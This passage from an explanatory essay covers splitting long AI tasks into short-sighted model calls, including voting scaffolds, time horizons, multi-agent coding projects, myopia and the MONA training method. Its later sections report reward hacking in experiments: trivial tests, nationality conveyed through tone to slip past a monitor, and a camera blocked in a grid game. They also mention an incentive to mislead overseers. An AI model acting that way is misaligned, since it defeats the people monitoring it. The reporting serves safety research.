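Discarding suspicious answers helped mainly by making repeated errors on the same move less likely. Answers of up to about 700 tokens were wrong roughly once in 1,000 times, but longer ones were wrong about one time in ten. Long answers were rare, so removing them hardly changed the average error rate. But they tended to occur on the same moves, where one wrong vote was likely to be followed by another. When the scaffold tried to repair badly formatted answers instead of discarding them, the first two votes were both wrong on far more moves than independent errors would produce.

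Even with this filter, one move took 18 rounds of voting. The correct answer won, but two wrong answers had nearly as many votes for a while. In the sample responses for both wrong answers, the model mistook the largest disk in a stack for the top one. The correct answer's lead grew when extra calls were made afterwards, so the model was not stuck on this move. But if the model had made that mistake most of the time on some move, the run would have ended there.

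MAKER's result is strong evidence about execution and says almost nothing about planning. Every call received the strategy, and Meyerson and colleagues explicitly set aside what they call insight, the work of finding one. Every call also read the rules and the goal of the whole puzzle. The calls were short-sighted, but they were not ignorant of the larger task, although the two rules would probably have worked without any mention of the goal. (Meyerson and colleagues regard the limited view of each call as a safety advantage, which depends on where a harmful goal could enter the chain.)

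Carrying out a plan this exact also doesn't require a language model. Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that a short program can solve the puzzle, which they chose to test whether systems built from model calls can handle longer and longer sequences of steps. A developer who used MAKER for real work would want it for steps that software cannot perform, such as reading a letter and deciding which department should answer it. Those steps are less uniform than moving disks, and some will be much harder than others.

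### Steps that voting makes worse

A single hard step can make an otherwise reliable chain fail. For example, a plan might have 200 ordinary steps, each of which a model gets right 95% of the time, and one harder step that it gets right only 40% of the time, always giving the same wrong answer when it fails. The table shows the chance of success with different voting rules.

| Lead required (k) | 200 ordinary steps | The hard step | All 201 steps |
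|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no voting) | 0.00004 | 0.40 | 0.00001 |
| 2 | 0.58 | 0.31 | 0.18 |
| 3 | 0.97 | 0.23 | 0.22 |
| 4 | 0.998 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| 10 | nearly 1 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

Requiring a lead of three votes takes the ordinary steps from almost certain failure to almost certain success, and raises the number of calls only from 200 to about 670. On the hard step, the odds of a correct answer are 2 to 3, and a larger required lead makes them smaller by raising them to a higher power. The whole chain does best with a lead of three, when it succeeds 22% of the time. It would almost always fail with a lead of ten. If there were two hard steps, its best chance of success would be only about 5%.

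The example depends on the model repeating the same mistake, because voting fails when one wrong answer gets more votes than the right one. If its wrong answers were all different, the right answer could win with 40% of the votes.

*LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbe, 2026) found steps like this in a puzzle called Checkers Jumping. A row of squares has n red checkers on the left, n blue ones on the right and an empty square between them. The aim is to swap the two colours by sliding checkers into the empty square or jumping them over a checker of the other colour. The solution takes (n + 1)<sup>2</sup> − 1 moves, or 195 for n = 13. As in MAKER, each call received the strategy and the current position, and returned one move and the new position.

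This way of dividing the work was much better than either having a model write the whole solution or letting each call make as many moves as it could before a fresh call took over. But with OpenAI's o4-mini, it stopped working after n = 11. The number of moves could not be the reason, because MAKER had made over a million moves with a weaker model.

The difference was in how the errors were spread across moves. In the Towers of Hanoi, o4-mini got each move right more than 92% of the time with up to 12 disks. In Checkers Jumping, it made almost no errors on most moves, but from n = 12 onwards it got a few of them wrong more than half the time. It usually chose the right move but wrote down the new position incorrectly. For example, when a red checker joined a long row of red checkers, o4-mini often left one out. GPT-5.2 instead added an extra blue one. Later calls had no record of earlier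 positions, so they could not detect or undo the mistake.

Pushkin and Abbe's remedy, LEAD, has some calls work on a longer stretch of the puzzle. At each move, the scaffold first makes eight ordinary calls. If they all return the same answer, it accepts that answer. Otherwise, it makes calls that each produce a run of eight moves, some starting from the current position and others from positions one or two moves earlier (or up to three moves earlier for GPT-5.2). Each run's answer for the disputed move counts as a vote, and the scaffold continues until one answer is three votes ahead.

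The table gives the percentage of attempts that solved the puzzle.

| Model | n | Moves | One move per call | With voting | LEAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 11 | 143 | 14 | 76 | 100 |
| o4-mini | 12 | 168 | 0 | 16 | 52 |
| o4-mini | 13 | 195 | 0 | 0 | 80 |
| GPT-5.2 | 13 | 195 | 0 | 20 | 100 |
| GPT-5.2 | 14 | 224 | 36 | 100 | 100 |
| GPT-5.2 | 15 | 255 | 0 | 0 | 87 |
| GPT-5.2 | 16 | 288 | 4 | 96 | 100 |

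With voting, GPT-5.2 nearly always solved the puzzle at n = 16 but never at n = 15, although n = 16 takes 33 more moves. The outcome depended on a few positions, and a longer puzzle did not always contain worse ones.

Pushkin and Abbe attribute their results mainly to looking ahead. If a model writes down a wrong position and has to continue from it, the next moves may not make sense, and the model can correct itself. Starting earlier also seems to have helped. On the move that GPT-5.2 found hardest at n = 15, it was right 50% of the time when the run began at that move, 74% when the run began one move earlier, and always when it began two or three moves earlier. The move was hard when a call was given the position without the recent moves that led to it.

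LEAD looks ahead only when the eight calls in its first stage disagree, so it misses a mistake that all eight make. If a model is right 40% of the time and always makes the same mistake when it is wrong, all eight calls will agree on the wrong answer only about 2% of the time. If it is right only 10% of the time, they will do so 43% of the time, and LEAD will accept the mistake. Looking ahead can therefore correct a step that the model sometimes gets right, but it protects much less against a mistake that the model nearly always makes.

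Some hard steps have simpler remedies. MAKER's filter rejected any position that did not contain each of the 20 disks exactly once. Pushkin and Abbe borrowed MAKER's voting rule to see what voting could achieve by itself. If their scaffold had also counted the checkers, it could have rejected every answer with a missing or extra checker. In the example with the 40% step, a program that could recognise every wrong answer would get the chain past that step every time, using two or three calls per usable answer. Pushkin and Abbe suggest numbering the checkers, because models have difficulty copying long rows of identical symbols. They also found that different models had trouble with different moves, so a chain that used several models might avoid some of the hard steps.

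These remedies depend on details of the task that the chain's designer may not know in advance. Meyerson and colleagues could estimate error rates before their main run because they knew the right move at every step. Someone with a new plan usually has no list of right answers, and may discover a hard step only when the chain fails there. A long, close vote is a useful warning, but it doesn't show which answer is right.

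### What a single agent run covers

A chain needs fewer pieces if each call or agent can reliably do more. To measure how much an agent can do, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, records how often it succeeds at a set of mostly software-related tasks, and records or estimates how long each task takes a human expert. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains that METR then fits a curve relating the agent's chance of success to the logarithm of the human time. The 50% time horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%. An agent with a five-hour horizon succeeds about half the time on tasks that take an expert five hours, though the agent may finish much sooner.

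METR's tests differ from the puzzles in two ways. The agents receive a goal without a list of steps, so they have to plan as well as execute. Each agent run is also itself a chain of calls, and the input to each call usually includes a record of what earlier calls did.

At the start of 2026, METR (2026) enlarged its set from 170 tasks to 228 and raised the number that take people at least eight hours from 14 to 31. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of about five hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which was released ten weeks later. The 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours because the model succeeded at almost everything in the set. Cotra, who had joined METR by then, had predicted in January that the longest horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year, but by March thought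 this was much too low.

METR's November 2026 update added tasks that take people far longer and tasks that are more open-ended. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that abilities are still growing fast and becoming harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities were still improving exponentially, but models remained weaker at work that requires judgment than at coding. For example, METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff considered none of the designs useful.

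The trend is more reliable than any individual horizon. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated the horizons while allowing for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The horizons' doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the human times were wrong by as much as people typically differ from each other.

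A model with a 12-hour horizon needs pieces shorter than 12 hours to complete a long chain reliably. It would succeed on 12-hour pieces only 50% of the time, so it would complete ten in a row about once in 1,000 attempts, and voting would not help. If failure were equally likely at every moment of a task, the model would succeed 95% of the time on pieces that take an expert about 53 minutes. Two hundred of these pieces add up to more than four weeks of expert work. With a lead of three votes, the formula gives a 97% chance of completing them all.

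That calculation assumes ideal conditions, in which the project has no hard steps, somebody has already divided it into 200 suitable pieces, and a scaffold can compare the results. MAKER counted two answers as the same only if they matched exactly, but two programmers given the same hour of work will almost never write identical programs. Meyerson and colleagues suggest that another model could judge whether two answers are equivalent, but that model's errors would then affect every vote. Running tests on each program would often be a better check.

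The assumption that risk grows steadily with time is also doubtful. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems on METR's 228 tasks. Tasks that take people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for the systems than tasks that take two minutes. Outside that range, difficulty rose roughly steadily with the logarithm of the time people take. Extending a horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

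### How small the pieces can usefully be

Fithian's result suggests a rough lower limit on the useful size of pieces in software work. Cutting a five-hour job into half-hour pieces should make each piece much more reliable, but cutting those into three-minute pieces should add little reliability and would create ten times as many handovers. The comparison is inexact because METR's tasks are complete jobs, and a fragment of a larger job may depend on information that a complete job doesn't need. This is a reason to expect very small fragments to do worse than the figures imply.

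In the puzzles, the best number of moves per call depended on how much information each call needed. One move per call was enough for the Towers of Hanoi, because the position of the 20 disks contains all the relevant information and fits on one line. In Checkers Jumping, the position was also complete in principle, but the models sometimes needed to have made the previous two or three moves in the same call. Ought's relay programmers had a much harder time, because no short note could describe the state of a half-solved mathematical problem.

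*The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of research on agents that work on long tasks, distinguishes between the number of steps in a task, the amount of text a model can read at once, and whether a system keeps information from one step to the next. MAKER, for example, handled over a million steps with short prompts and kept only the latest move and position. Chen and colleagues also report that the scaffold, rather than the model, often limits how long a task an agent can complete, and that the same model can complete longer tasks in a better scaffold. This depends partly on where the scaffold divides the work. A piece of work should end where its result is short to describe and easy to check, such as a function that passes its tests.

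MAKER used the same two-rule strategy for every move. A plan for a real project might run to thousands of words, with different parts relevant to different steps. A scaffold that gave the whole plan to every call would use most of its compute on reading it and would reveal the purpose of the work to every call. If the scaffold gave each call only the relevant part, someone would have to choose that part correctly for every step, including steps where the plan no longer matched events.

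As models improve, developers have less reason to split tasks into very small pieces. In 2025, adding 2,000 numbers took hundreds of calls to a model that answered directly, but only one call to GPT-5. Larger pieces require fewer handovers and let the model correct its mistakes within a call, but they also reveal more of the project in each call. Someone who wanted to hide a long plan's purpose from the model in each call would have to use smaller pieces than they would choose for reliability alone, and would face more hard steps as a result.

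## Can making the plan be divided as well as carrying it out?

Every call in MAKER's run of a million moves worked from a strategy that people had put in the prompt. A chain that made its own plans would also have to divide the work of finding the strategy. The idea that planning divides contains three separate claims:

- **Existence:** some arrangement of small, self-contained steps would produce the plan.
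- **Findability:** a person or a model can find that arrangement without first doing all the planning in one piece.
- **Affordability:** running the steps costs no more than somebody could pay.

The existence claim is almost certainly true. The disagreement is about the other two.

### A division always exists

Ought made a theoretical argument that workers who each perform one step of a Turing machine could together carry out any computation. *Memory Augmented Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (Schuurmans, 2023) showed that an existing language model could perform those steps.

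A model that reads a limited amount of text can receive only a limited number of different prompts, which restricts what it can compute in a single call. Schuurmans gave such a model an external memory, a table of named values that includes the next prompt. The scaffold fetches that prompt, fills in any other values it refers to and sends it to the model. It then searches the reply for new values, stores them and repeats the process until the next prompt is "halt". Schuurmans limited the scaffold to simple text matching so that it could not be the source of the computing power.

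The prompts imitate a very small universal Turing machine, which can run any program written on its tape. It has 15 states and two symbols, 0 and 1. Each state has a prompt that specifies which symbol to write, which way to move along the tape and which prompt to use next, depending on the symbol just read. One state does the same thing for either symbol, so there are only 29 cases. Google's Flan-U-PaLM 540B, with its randomness turned off, got all 29 right, so the chain of prompts can run any program if it has enough memory and time. *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (2024) extends the result to a model with no external memory, which can simulate a universal Turing machine if its chain of thought can grow without limit.

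If a strategist's thinking is a computation, some chain of calls would reproduce it. Each call would only read a 0 or a 1 and write a 0 or a 1. No single call would involve looking ahead or contain any hint of what the strategist was thinking about.

As in Ought's version, somebody else has to supply the program. If a far-sighted person or model wrote it on the tape, the chain shows only that carrying out a plan can be divided. Schuurmans wrote the prompts by hand, which was difficult. Some other models failed, and Flan-U-PaLM could not reliably follow instructions of the form "if this, do A, otherwise do B", so Schuurmans had to rewrite each one as a default action followed by a single exception.

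Imitating a large model one arithmetic operation at a time would also be impractically slow. A model with 540 billion parameters performs about a trillion operations for each token, which is a word or part of a word. A chain that did one operation per call would need about a trillion calls per token. At one call per second, each token would take more than 30,000 years.

Meyerson and colleagues point out that every model already runs as a long series of tiny operations on a chip, so its work can certainly be divided at that level. They hope that most problems can also be divided into larger pieces, which are still small but can be described in words. They leave open whether some important problems have no such division, or have one that would take too much computation to find.

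### Who finds the strategy

Meyerson and colleagues gave MAKER the strategy for the Towers of Hanoi that language models suggest most often when they aren't given one, so MAKER could have started from a model's own strategy. But this would not have shown that insight can be divided, because a single call would have produced the whole strategy, probably by recalling a well-known solution.

The puzzle also shows how much foresight can go into a short rule. Before the largest disk can move, the player has to pile the other 19 on the middle peg, even though they all belong on the third. A player who moved disks only to the peg where they belong would get stuck after one move. Calls that follow the two rules make these detours without reasoning about why they are needed, because whoever discovered the rules already did that reasoning.

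In a smaller experiment, Meyerson and colleagues let the calls choose the division themselves. The task was to multiply two five-digit or two six-digit numbers, and every call used gpt-4.1-mini. For each problem, the scaffold did the following:

1. It asked several calls to split the problem into two simpler ones and to say how to combine the answers.
2. It had other calls vote on these proposals until one had k votes.
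3. It treated each of the two simpler problems in the same way, until a problem could not be split or the tree reached a fixed depth.
4. It had calls solve the smallest problems, again with a vote.
5. It combined the answers on the way back up, with a vote at each stage.

With enough votes, the system solved every five-digit problem and about 95% of the six-digit ones. In both cases it did better than a single call.

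In the main experiment, the scaffold counted identical answers as votes. Two good ways of splitting a problem can look nothing alike, so here the calls vote by choosing the best from a set of proposals. This avoids the problem that exact matching has with open-ended work, but it depends on the calls being able to identify a good division.

Multiplication is easy to divide into smaller problems. Schools teach several ways to do it, and a model can check a proposed split with simple algebra. The system found divisions, but its model had almost certainly seen that kind many times in training. By contrast, a bad division of a strategic plan may look as sensible as a good one until the work is far along.

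### Ramanujan's street

Some people doubt that insight can be divided. *Can HCH epistemically dominate Ramanujan?*, by Alex Zhu, gives the example of the mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan, who was known for sudden insights that he could not explain. A friend once read him a puzzle about a street of 50 to 500 houses, numbered from 1. The house numbers on either side of one house add up to the same total, and the task is to find that house's number and how many houses the street has. Ramanujan answered with a continued fraction, a kind of nested fraction, which solved the puzzle for streets of every length. He said that he had known at once that the answer was a continued fraction, and had then asked himself which one.

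Short-sighted workers could easily solve the puzzle as stated. A coordinator could give each of 451 workers one street length from 50 to 500 and ask whether any house on that street divides it evenly. The worker with 288 houses would report house 204, and all the others would report failure. But neither the workers nor the coordinator would have found the continued fraction, which is the general method for solving the puzzle.

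Zhu accepts that step-by-step reasoning in words is enough to check Ramanujan's results. Other mathematicians have since proved almost all of the nearly 3,900 correct. But Zhu knows of no later mathematician who reasoned in Ramanujan's style, and sees no reason to think that breaking reasoning into explicit steps would reproduce the intuitions behind the results.

Zhu was questioning a property that Christiano hoped HCH would have. In *Towards formalizing universality*, Christiano compares a system A that answers questions, such as HCH, with any computation C to which an observer could reasonably ascribe beliefs. A chess program, for example, might choose moves that make sense only if a pawn is worth a certain amount. A dominates C if an observer who learned about the beliefs of both would always rely on A's. Let 𝔼 stand for the observer's expectations, 𝔼<sub>A</sub> and 𝔼<sub>C</sub> for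 those of A and C, and Φ for any simple fact about the beliefs of A and C. Then, for every bounded quantity X,

𝔼[X | Φ(𝔼<sub>A</sub>, 𝔼<sub>C</sub>)] = 𝔼[𝔼<sub>A</sub>[X] | Φ(𝔼<sub>A</sub>, 𝔼<sub>C</sub>)]

For example, if A puts the chance of rain at 70% and C puts it at 20%, an observer who hears both figures will put it at about 70%. C's figure adds nothing because A has already taken C's evidence into account.

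A system is universal if it dominates every computation when its budget is only slightly larger than that computation's. Christiano hopes, for instance, that for some constant k, one version of HCH with k times the budget would dominate the same version with the original budget. Universality is a much stronger property than the ability to run any program, which Schuurmans's machine has, because HCH would also have to understand what the program in effect knows, using a reasonable amount of computation.

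Christiano describes how HCH might adopt an intuition that nobody in it has. Suppose a program makes good predictions by deducing them from a few assumptions, such as that Bob's eyes are more likely to twitch when he is lying. HCH can work out that these assumptions would make the past observations likely, and so come to trust them. It can then make the same deductions and reach all of the program's conclusions.

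A harder case is a program that fills in a large table of numbers by solving an optimisation problem, and reads its forecast from one corner of the table. HCH could easily learn from experience that the forecasts are good. Discovering what the other numbers represent, and therefore what else the program has computed about the world, would be much harder. Christiano hopes that this would not be much harder than finding the program, but calls the discussion speculative. He does not expect every good method of reasoning to have an understandable argument in its favour. He is tentatively optimistic about cases where one reasoner deliberately designs another, and much more worried about opaque computations that "just work", which seem to include Ramanujan's flashes of insight.

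A reply to Zhu's post suggests that, to match a theorem-prover that reasons like Ramanujan, HCH might have to take the prover apart, develop a theory of why it works and then reproduce its reasoning. The resources HCH needs could grow much faster than the prover's own. In that case a way to divide the work would exist, and people might even know how to look for it, but they would not have the resources to use it.

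Christiano also notes that people can use some of their knowledge only when they see a lot of information at once. If each person in the tree sees very little, the tree can't use that knowledge, so it is not universal by the strict definition. Even so, Christiano wants to restrict what each person sees, because people may behave badly when they receive arbitrarily complicated inputs.

The objection is less serious for chains of model calls than for HCH. The workers in HCH are people, who have to put their reasoning into words to pass it on. Each call to a language model can draw on all the intuitions the model acquired in training, so nobody has to explain or divide them. Zhu's example assumes a machine that reasons like Ramanujan. A developer with access to such a model would need the necessary insight from only one call. But that call would have to include enough of the problem for the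 model to reach the insight, so it could not be one of the calls that contain no information about the larger task.

Checking ideas is also easier to divide than discovering them, which helps a chain when checking takes little effort. Thousands of calls can generate ideas with little reasoning if a program or another call can reliably pick out the good ones. This is often possible in mathematics, but usually not for a plan that depends on how other people will react, because the decisive check is to carry it out.

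### A compiler with nobody in charge

Large software projects are a practical test of whether models can divide work for themselves. *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (Carlini, February 2026) describes how 16 agents running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a compiler for the programming language C, which translates code that people can read into instructions for a particular kind of chip. The agents worked for two weeks without internet access, and the model calls cost just under $20,000. The compiler has 100,000 lines of code. It can build Linux, a widely used operating system, for three families of chips, and it passes 99% of the tests in most standard test suites.

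No agent coordinated the others. Each agent began a session with no memory of earlier ones, so it had to read the shared notes and code before choosing a task, usually the most obvious next one. It claimed the task by saving a text file in a shared folder. If two agents claimed the same task, the software managing the shared files forced the second to choose another. When an agent finished, it merged its changes with the other agents' changes, and a new session started.

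This is close to Ought's relay, but with much longer turns. There were nearly 2,000 sessions, so the average session cost about $10, read a million tokens, wrote 70,000, and added 50 lines to the finished compiler.

The agents also had tests that revealed their mistakes, which the relay players lacked. Carlini spent most of his effort on the agents' environment, especially the tests, because agents with a faulty test would solve the wrong problem. He collected high-quality test suites, watched for mistakes and wrote new tests to catch them. Late in the project, new features kept breaking old ones, so he added automatic checks that made it harder for agents to submit such changes. In Ought's longest relay, one wrong digit remained at the end because nothing showed the players where the error was.

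Whoever wrote a suite of several hundred failing tests also divided up the work. Each failing test is a small task with a clear description and an automatic check, and an agent can work on it without considering the others. The agents could do without a coordinator partly because the people who wrote the tests had already done much of a coordinator's job.

This arrangement stopped helping when the agents tried to compile Linux, which was effectively one enormous test. All 16 agents ran into the same bug, fixed it and overwrote each other's changes, so having 16 agents was no better than having one.

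Carlini found a way to divide the problem. He used GCC, an established C compiler, to compile a random selection of most of the files in Linux, and the agents' compiler to compile the rest. If the resulting system worked, the files compiled by the agents' compiler were not causing the problem. If it failed, an agent could recompile some of those files with GCC and try again, until it had narrowed down the fault. This let each agent look for different bugs in different files. Some pairs of files worked separately but failed together, and finding them required another technique.

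The agents could do the work once it was divided, but they did not find this division themselves. Carlini's solution also depended on having a correct compiler, GCC, to compare against, and somebody with a plan that nobody has carried out before has no equivalent.

The agents' compiler still can't handle one stage of starting Linux on a common type of chip. The code for that stage must fit in 32 kilobytes, but the agents' version took up more than 60, so their compiler hands the stage to GCC. Carlini tried hard to fix this and several other weaknesses, but only partly succeeded because changes often broke something that already worked.

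These limits change as models improve. The previous version, Opus 4.5, could write a compiler that passed large test suites, but that compiler could not compile any large real project. Earlier Opus 4 models could barely produce a working compiler. The experiment is therefore weak evidence of what later models can divide without help.

Chris Lattner, who created several well-known compilers and programming languages, reviewed the code and was generally impressed. According to Willison (2026), in *The Claude C Compiler*, Lattner concluded that AI now automates implementation, making the design and long-term care of software more important. C compilers have existed for decades, so the agents were building a familiar kind of program to a known specification. Carlini also chose parts of the overall design but left the details to the agents.

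### Planners and workers

Cursor, a company that makes AI programming tools, went further in letting models divide up the work. In January 2026 it reported running hundreds of agents at once on a single project. According to ZenML, a software company that summarises such projects, Cursor first tried agents of equal rank that coordinated among themselves, but they delayed each other while waiting for access to shared work and avoided risky tasks.

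Cursor replaced this arrangement with a hierarchy, which Willison (2026) describes in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*. Planners and sub-planners created tasks, workers carried them out, and a judge agent decided at the end of each cycle whether the project was finished. The agents wrote over a million lines of code for a web browser in a week, with no human intervention. Goldman (2026) reported in *Cursor used a swarm of AI agents powered by OpenAI* that Cursor's chief executive, Michael Truell, said the browser "kind of works". ZenML lists other projects, including a three-week change to an existing program's framework that added 266,000 lines of code and deleted 193,000.

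This is the best evidence here that models can find a workable division of a large project. People did not write the task list, and no single agent could have considered a million lines of code at once. Sub-planners also divided the planning by taking over parts of the project and breaking them down further.

However, a web browser is another familiar kind of program, and public standards describe in great detail what it should do. Planners do not have to discover that a browser needs one part to read web pages and another to draw them on the screen. The hierarchy also depended on planners that looked at more than one task, and Cursor adopted it only after agents of equal rank had failed to coordinate. Carlini's agents managed without a hierarchy, perhaps because there were only 16 of them and the tests supplied so many separate tasks.

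The two projects also differed greatly in how many tokens they used. Carlini's agents read and wrote a little over 2 billion tokens, or about 21,000 for each line of the finished compiler. Cursor's agents used trillions of tokens for a little over a million lines, or on the order of a million tokens per line. The projects are too different for a fair comparison, and much of the total is probably agents rereading the same material. But the figures show that a way of dividing the work can be good enough to finish the job and still waste a lot of work. A company may accept that waste for a demonstration. Cursor's *Expanding our long-running agents research preview* (2026) shows that the company soon offered customers a long-running agent based on this research.

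### Planning one subtask at a time

A system can also plan one subtask at a time, without ever writing out a full plan. *LongHorizon-Harness* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a scaffold with three roles. A manager reads the original task and a record of what is finished, then chooses one subtask and specifies how to tell when it is done. An executor carries out the subtask in a fresh session. It receives the manager's record and any relevant reports on earlier subtasks, but not the step-by-step history of earlier executors' work. An auditor then inspects the result but cannot change it. The manager updates the record from the auditor's report, ignoring the executor's own claims of success, and chooses the next subtask.

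The table compares the percentage of tasks completed with the same model in each role to the percentage completed by an ordinary agent that does everything in one continuous session.

| Tasks and model | One session | Manager, executor and auditor |
|---|---|---|
| WeaveBench, Qwen 3.7-Plus | 51.8 | 80.7 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1, Qwen 3.7-Plus | 69.7 | 77.2 |
| OSWorld 2.0, Qwen 3.7-Plus | 2.8 | 8.3 |
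| OSWorld 2.0 (34 tasks), Claude Opus 4.7 | 20.0 | 34.3 |

WeaveBench has 114 tasks that combine work in several programs, and the scaffold raised the number Qwen completed from 59 to 92. On OSWorld 2.0, which tests longer jobs on a desktop computer, the number rose from three to nine out of 108 (8.3%). A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.8, completed 20.6% of the same tasks without this scaffold, under somewhat different conditions. Dividing the work helped Qwen but did not make up for the difference between the models.

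The gains show that a model can often choose the next subtask well from a short, accurate record, without remembering how it reached that point. Although the system divides the work into short sessions, the manager, executor and auditor all read the original task in every round, so the gains do not show that a model can choose well without knowing the goal.

The manager's method also suits some plans better than others. The manager compares the record with the original task and chooses an unmet requirement that it can make progress on now. This works when requirements can be met one after another and stay met. In the Towers of Hanoi, an auditor who counted the disks in their final place would see no lasting progress until the largest disk moved, halfway through the solution. A manager would have to know in advance why it was worth moving the smaller disks to the middle peg first, or have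 a rule from somebody who knew.

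## Where does a harmful goal sit if every call is short-sighted?

In the system with a manager, an executor and an auditor, every call had access to the original task, so the goal was easy to find. A chain of calls can also pursue a goal that appears in only one prompt, or in none. The goal can come from notes, scores or a rule for choosing among outputs, while each call does only its own task.

### Short-sighted training and short-sighted choice

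Researchers use "myopic" to describe both how developers train a model and how the model makes decisions. The AI researcher Richard Ngo defines a myopic reinforcement learner by its training, which aims only at the reward for the next step. (In reinforcement learning, a model tries out actions, and training makes the ones that earn rewards more likely.) Training more often aims at a sum of rewards:

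r<sub>0</sub> + γr<sub>1</sub> + γ<sup>2</sup>r<sub>2</sub> + …

Here r<sub>0</sub> is the immediate reward, r<sub>1</sub> and r<sub>2</sub> are rewards at later steps, and γ is a number from 0 to 1 that determines how much later rewards count. Myopic training sets γ to 0, which leaves only r<sub>0</sub>.

Ngo distinguishes this from a way of deciding in which an agent does not choose actions directly for their long-term consequences. The inference from factored cognition to harmful plans is about calls that decide this way, regardless of how developers trained them.

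Consequentialist reasoning is the opposite of myopic reasoning. Arbital's *Consequentialist cognition* defines it as doing X because you forecast that X will lead to an outcome you prefer. Vaniver, who writes about alignment, gives the example of asking a model what two times two is. A myopic model says "four" because that is the answer, while a consequentialist model might say "five" if it expected that to lead to an outcome it preferred.

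A model trained myopically can still make far-sighted choices. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) propose a form of myopic training in *MONA*, but warn that it only removes an incentive that reinforcement learning would otherwise create. If developers have given the model a lasting character in some other way, it may still pursue aims over many steps.

The reverse can also happen, and is harder to detect. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gives the example of a cat whose brain changes slightly each time it fails to catch a mouse. The cat later reacts partly out of habit, and its habits help it catch mice because past successes and failures shaped them. Training calls on the final result of a long chain could create similar habits. A call might then favour an output that improves the result 20 steps later without forecasting anything,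 and a researcher who looked for planning inside the call would find none. OpenAI did not train its book-summarising model this way.

### Foresight in the scores

Short-sighted choices can produce far-sighted behaviour if the foresight comes from somewhere else. Suppose option A gives a reward of 1 now and nothing later, while option B gives nothing now and 10 at the next step. A call that picks the highest immediate reward takes A, whereas an agent that maximises the sum above takes B if γ is more than 0.1.

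Now suppose a forecaster has given each option a score equal to its total payoff, so A scores 1 and B scores 10. A call that picks the higher score will choose B just by comparing two numbers in its prompt. It needs no information about what they measure, because the foresight is already in the scores.

The same method works for long plans. If each option's score is the total payoff from choosing it and then continuing optimally, a call that always picks the highest score will follow the best plan. In the Towers of Hanoi, a table could list the fewest moves needed to finish from every position. A call that always moved to the reachable position with the lowest number would make the necessary detours without any strategy in its prompt. But with 20 disks, the table would need 3<sup>20</sup> entries, or about 3.5 billion, and someone would have to calculate them first.

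The forecaster could also be a myopic model call. If the scaffold asks how much option B will pay in total, the call can answer as accurately as possible without considering what its answer will cause. It thinks about the future because the question is about the future. "No call looks ahead" could therefore mean that no call chooses its output for its later consequences, or that no call thinks about the future at all. A chain that plans for itself could easily meet the first condition. To meet the second as well, it would need forecasts from a person, a stored table or some other source outside the calls.

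Christiano proposed a similar arrangement in 2014, which he called approval-directed agents. Such an agent takes the action its overseer would rate most highly, rather than the one the agent itself expects to have the best results. If the overseer approves of B because of the 10 it will yield later, the agent takes B.

Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind turned this into a training method, Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA). At each step, the model tries to maximise

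r<sup>I</sup> + r<sup>A</sup>

where r<sup>I</sup> is the immediate reward and r<sup>A</sup> is an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. Rewards from later steps have no effect on how the model learns to act now. The method is meant to prevent multi-step reward hacking, in which a model earns a high reward through a series of actions that its designers would not want. At least two of the actions must be necessary, and neither can be enough by itself.

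### What MONA prevented

Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three settings, using the same rewards for both methods.

In a programming task, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten tests and then a program to pass them. It earned one reward for correct tests, even if they didn't cover the whole problem, and another for a program that passed them. With ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests, such as tests that all had the same answer, and then programs that passed them without solving the problem. It earned high rewards, but its programs did badly on separate, better tests. The model trained with MONA earned lower rewards but wrote better programs.

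The second setting is closer to a chain of calls. The model first rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected the loan after reading only the rewritten version. A monitor read everything the model wrote and penalised any mention of nationality. Farquhar and colleagues built the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision, while cash flow did so only 70% of the time.

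With ordinary training, the model's decisions were more accurate than they could have been without using nationality, yet the monitor found almost nothing to penalise. The model had learned to vary the tone of its summaries with the applicant's nationality. It described a Welsh teacher as having a very low ratio of debt to income, but an English teacher with identical finances as having very little disposable income. When Farquhar and colleagues changed only the nationality in the applications, the model's performance fell sharply, which showed that its decisions depended on nationality. With MONA, the change made no difference, and the model did about as well as it could without using nationality.

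The third setting was a simple grid game with two boxes and a hole. Each box in the hole earned one point, and each step subtracted 0.01. A camera monitored the hole, and the game ended when it detected a box going in. Agents that planned far enough ahead learned to block the camera with one box and then push both into the hole. With MONA, the agent pushed in one box and the game ended, as intended. Its approval scores came from a table like the one for the Towers of Hanoi, calculated for an agent that played as its designers wanted. When Farquhar and colleagues added random errors to the table, the agent had to look further ahead to do well, but it still did well without cheating over a range of look-ahead distances.

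MONA's protection depends on where the approval comes from. In a further test on the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues replaced the overseer's opinion of each summary with a score based on whether a frozen copy of the model made the correct decision after reading it. Training was still myopic, but the model again learned to convey nationality through tone, because the frozen copy responded to it. Each summary's score now depended on the result of a later step, so training on the current score alone could still reward the model for influencing that step.

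Even when approval is based on the overseer's opinion, the model has an incentive to mislead the overseer about its current action. It can also cheat within a single step, for example by writing a program that recognises the tests and returns the expected answers.

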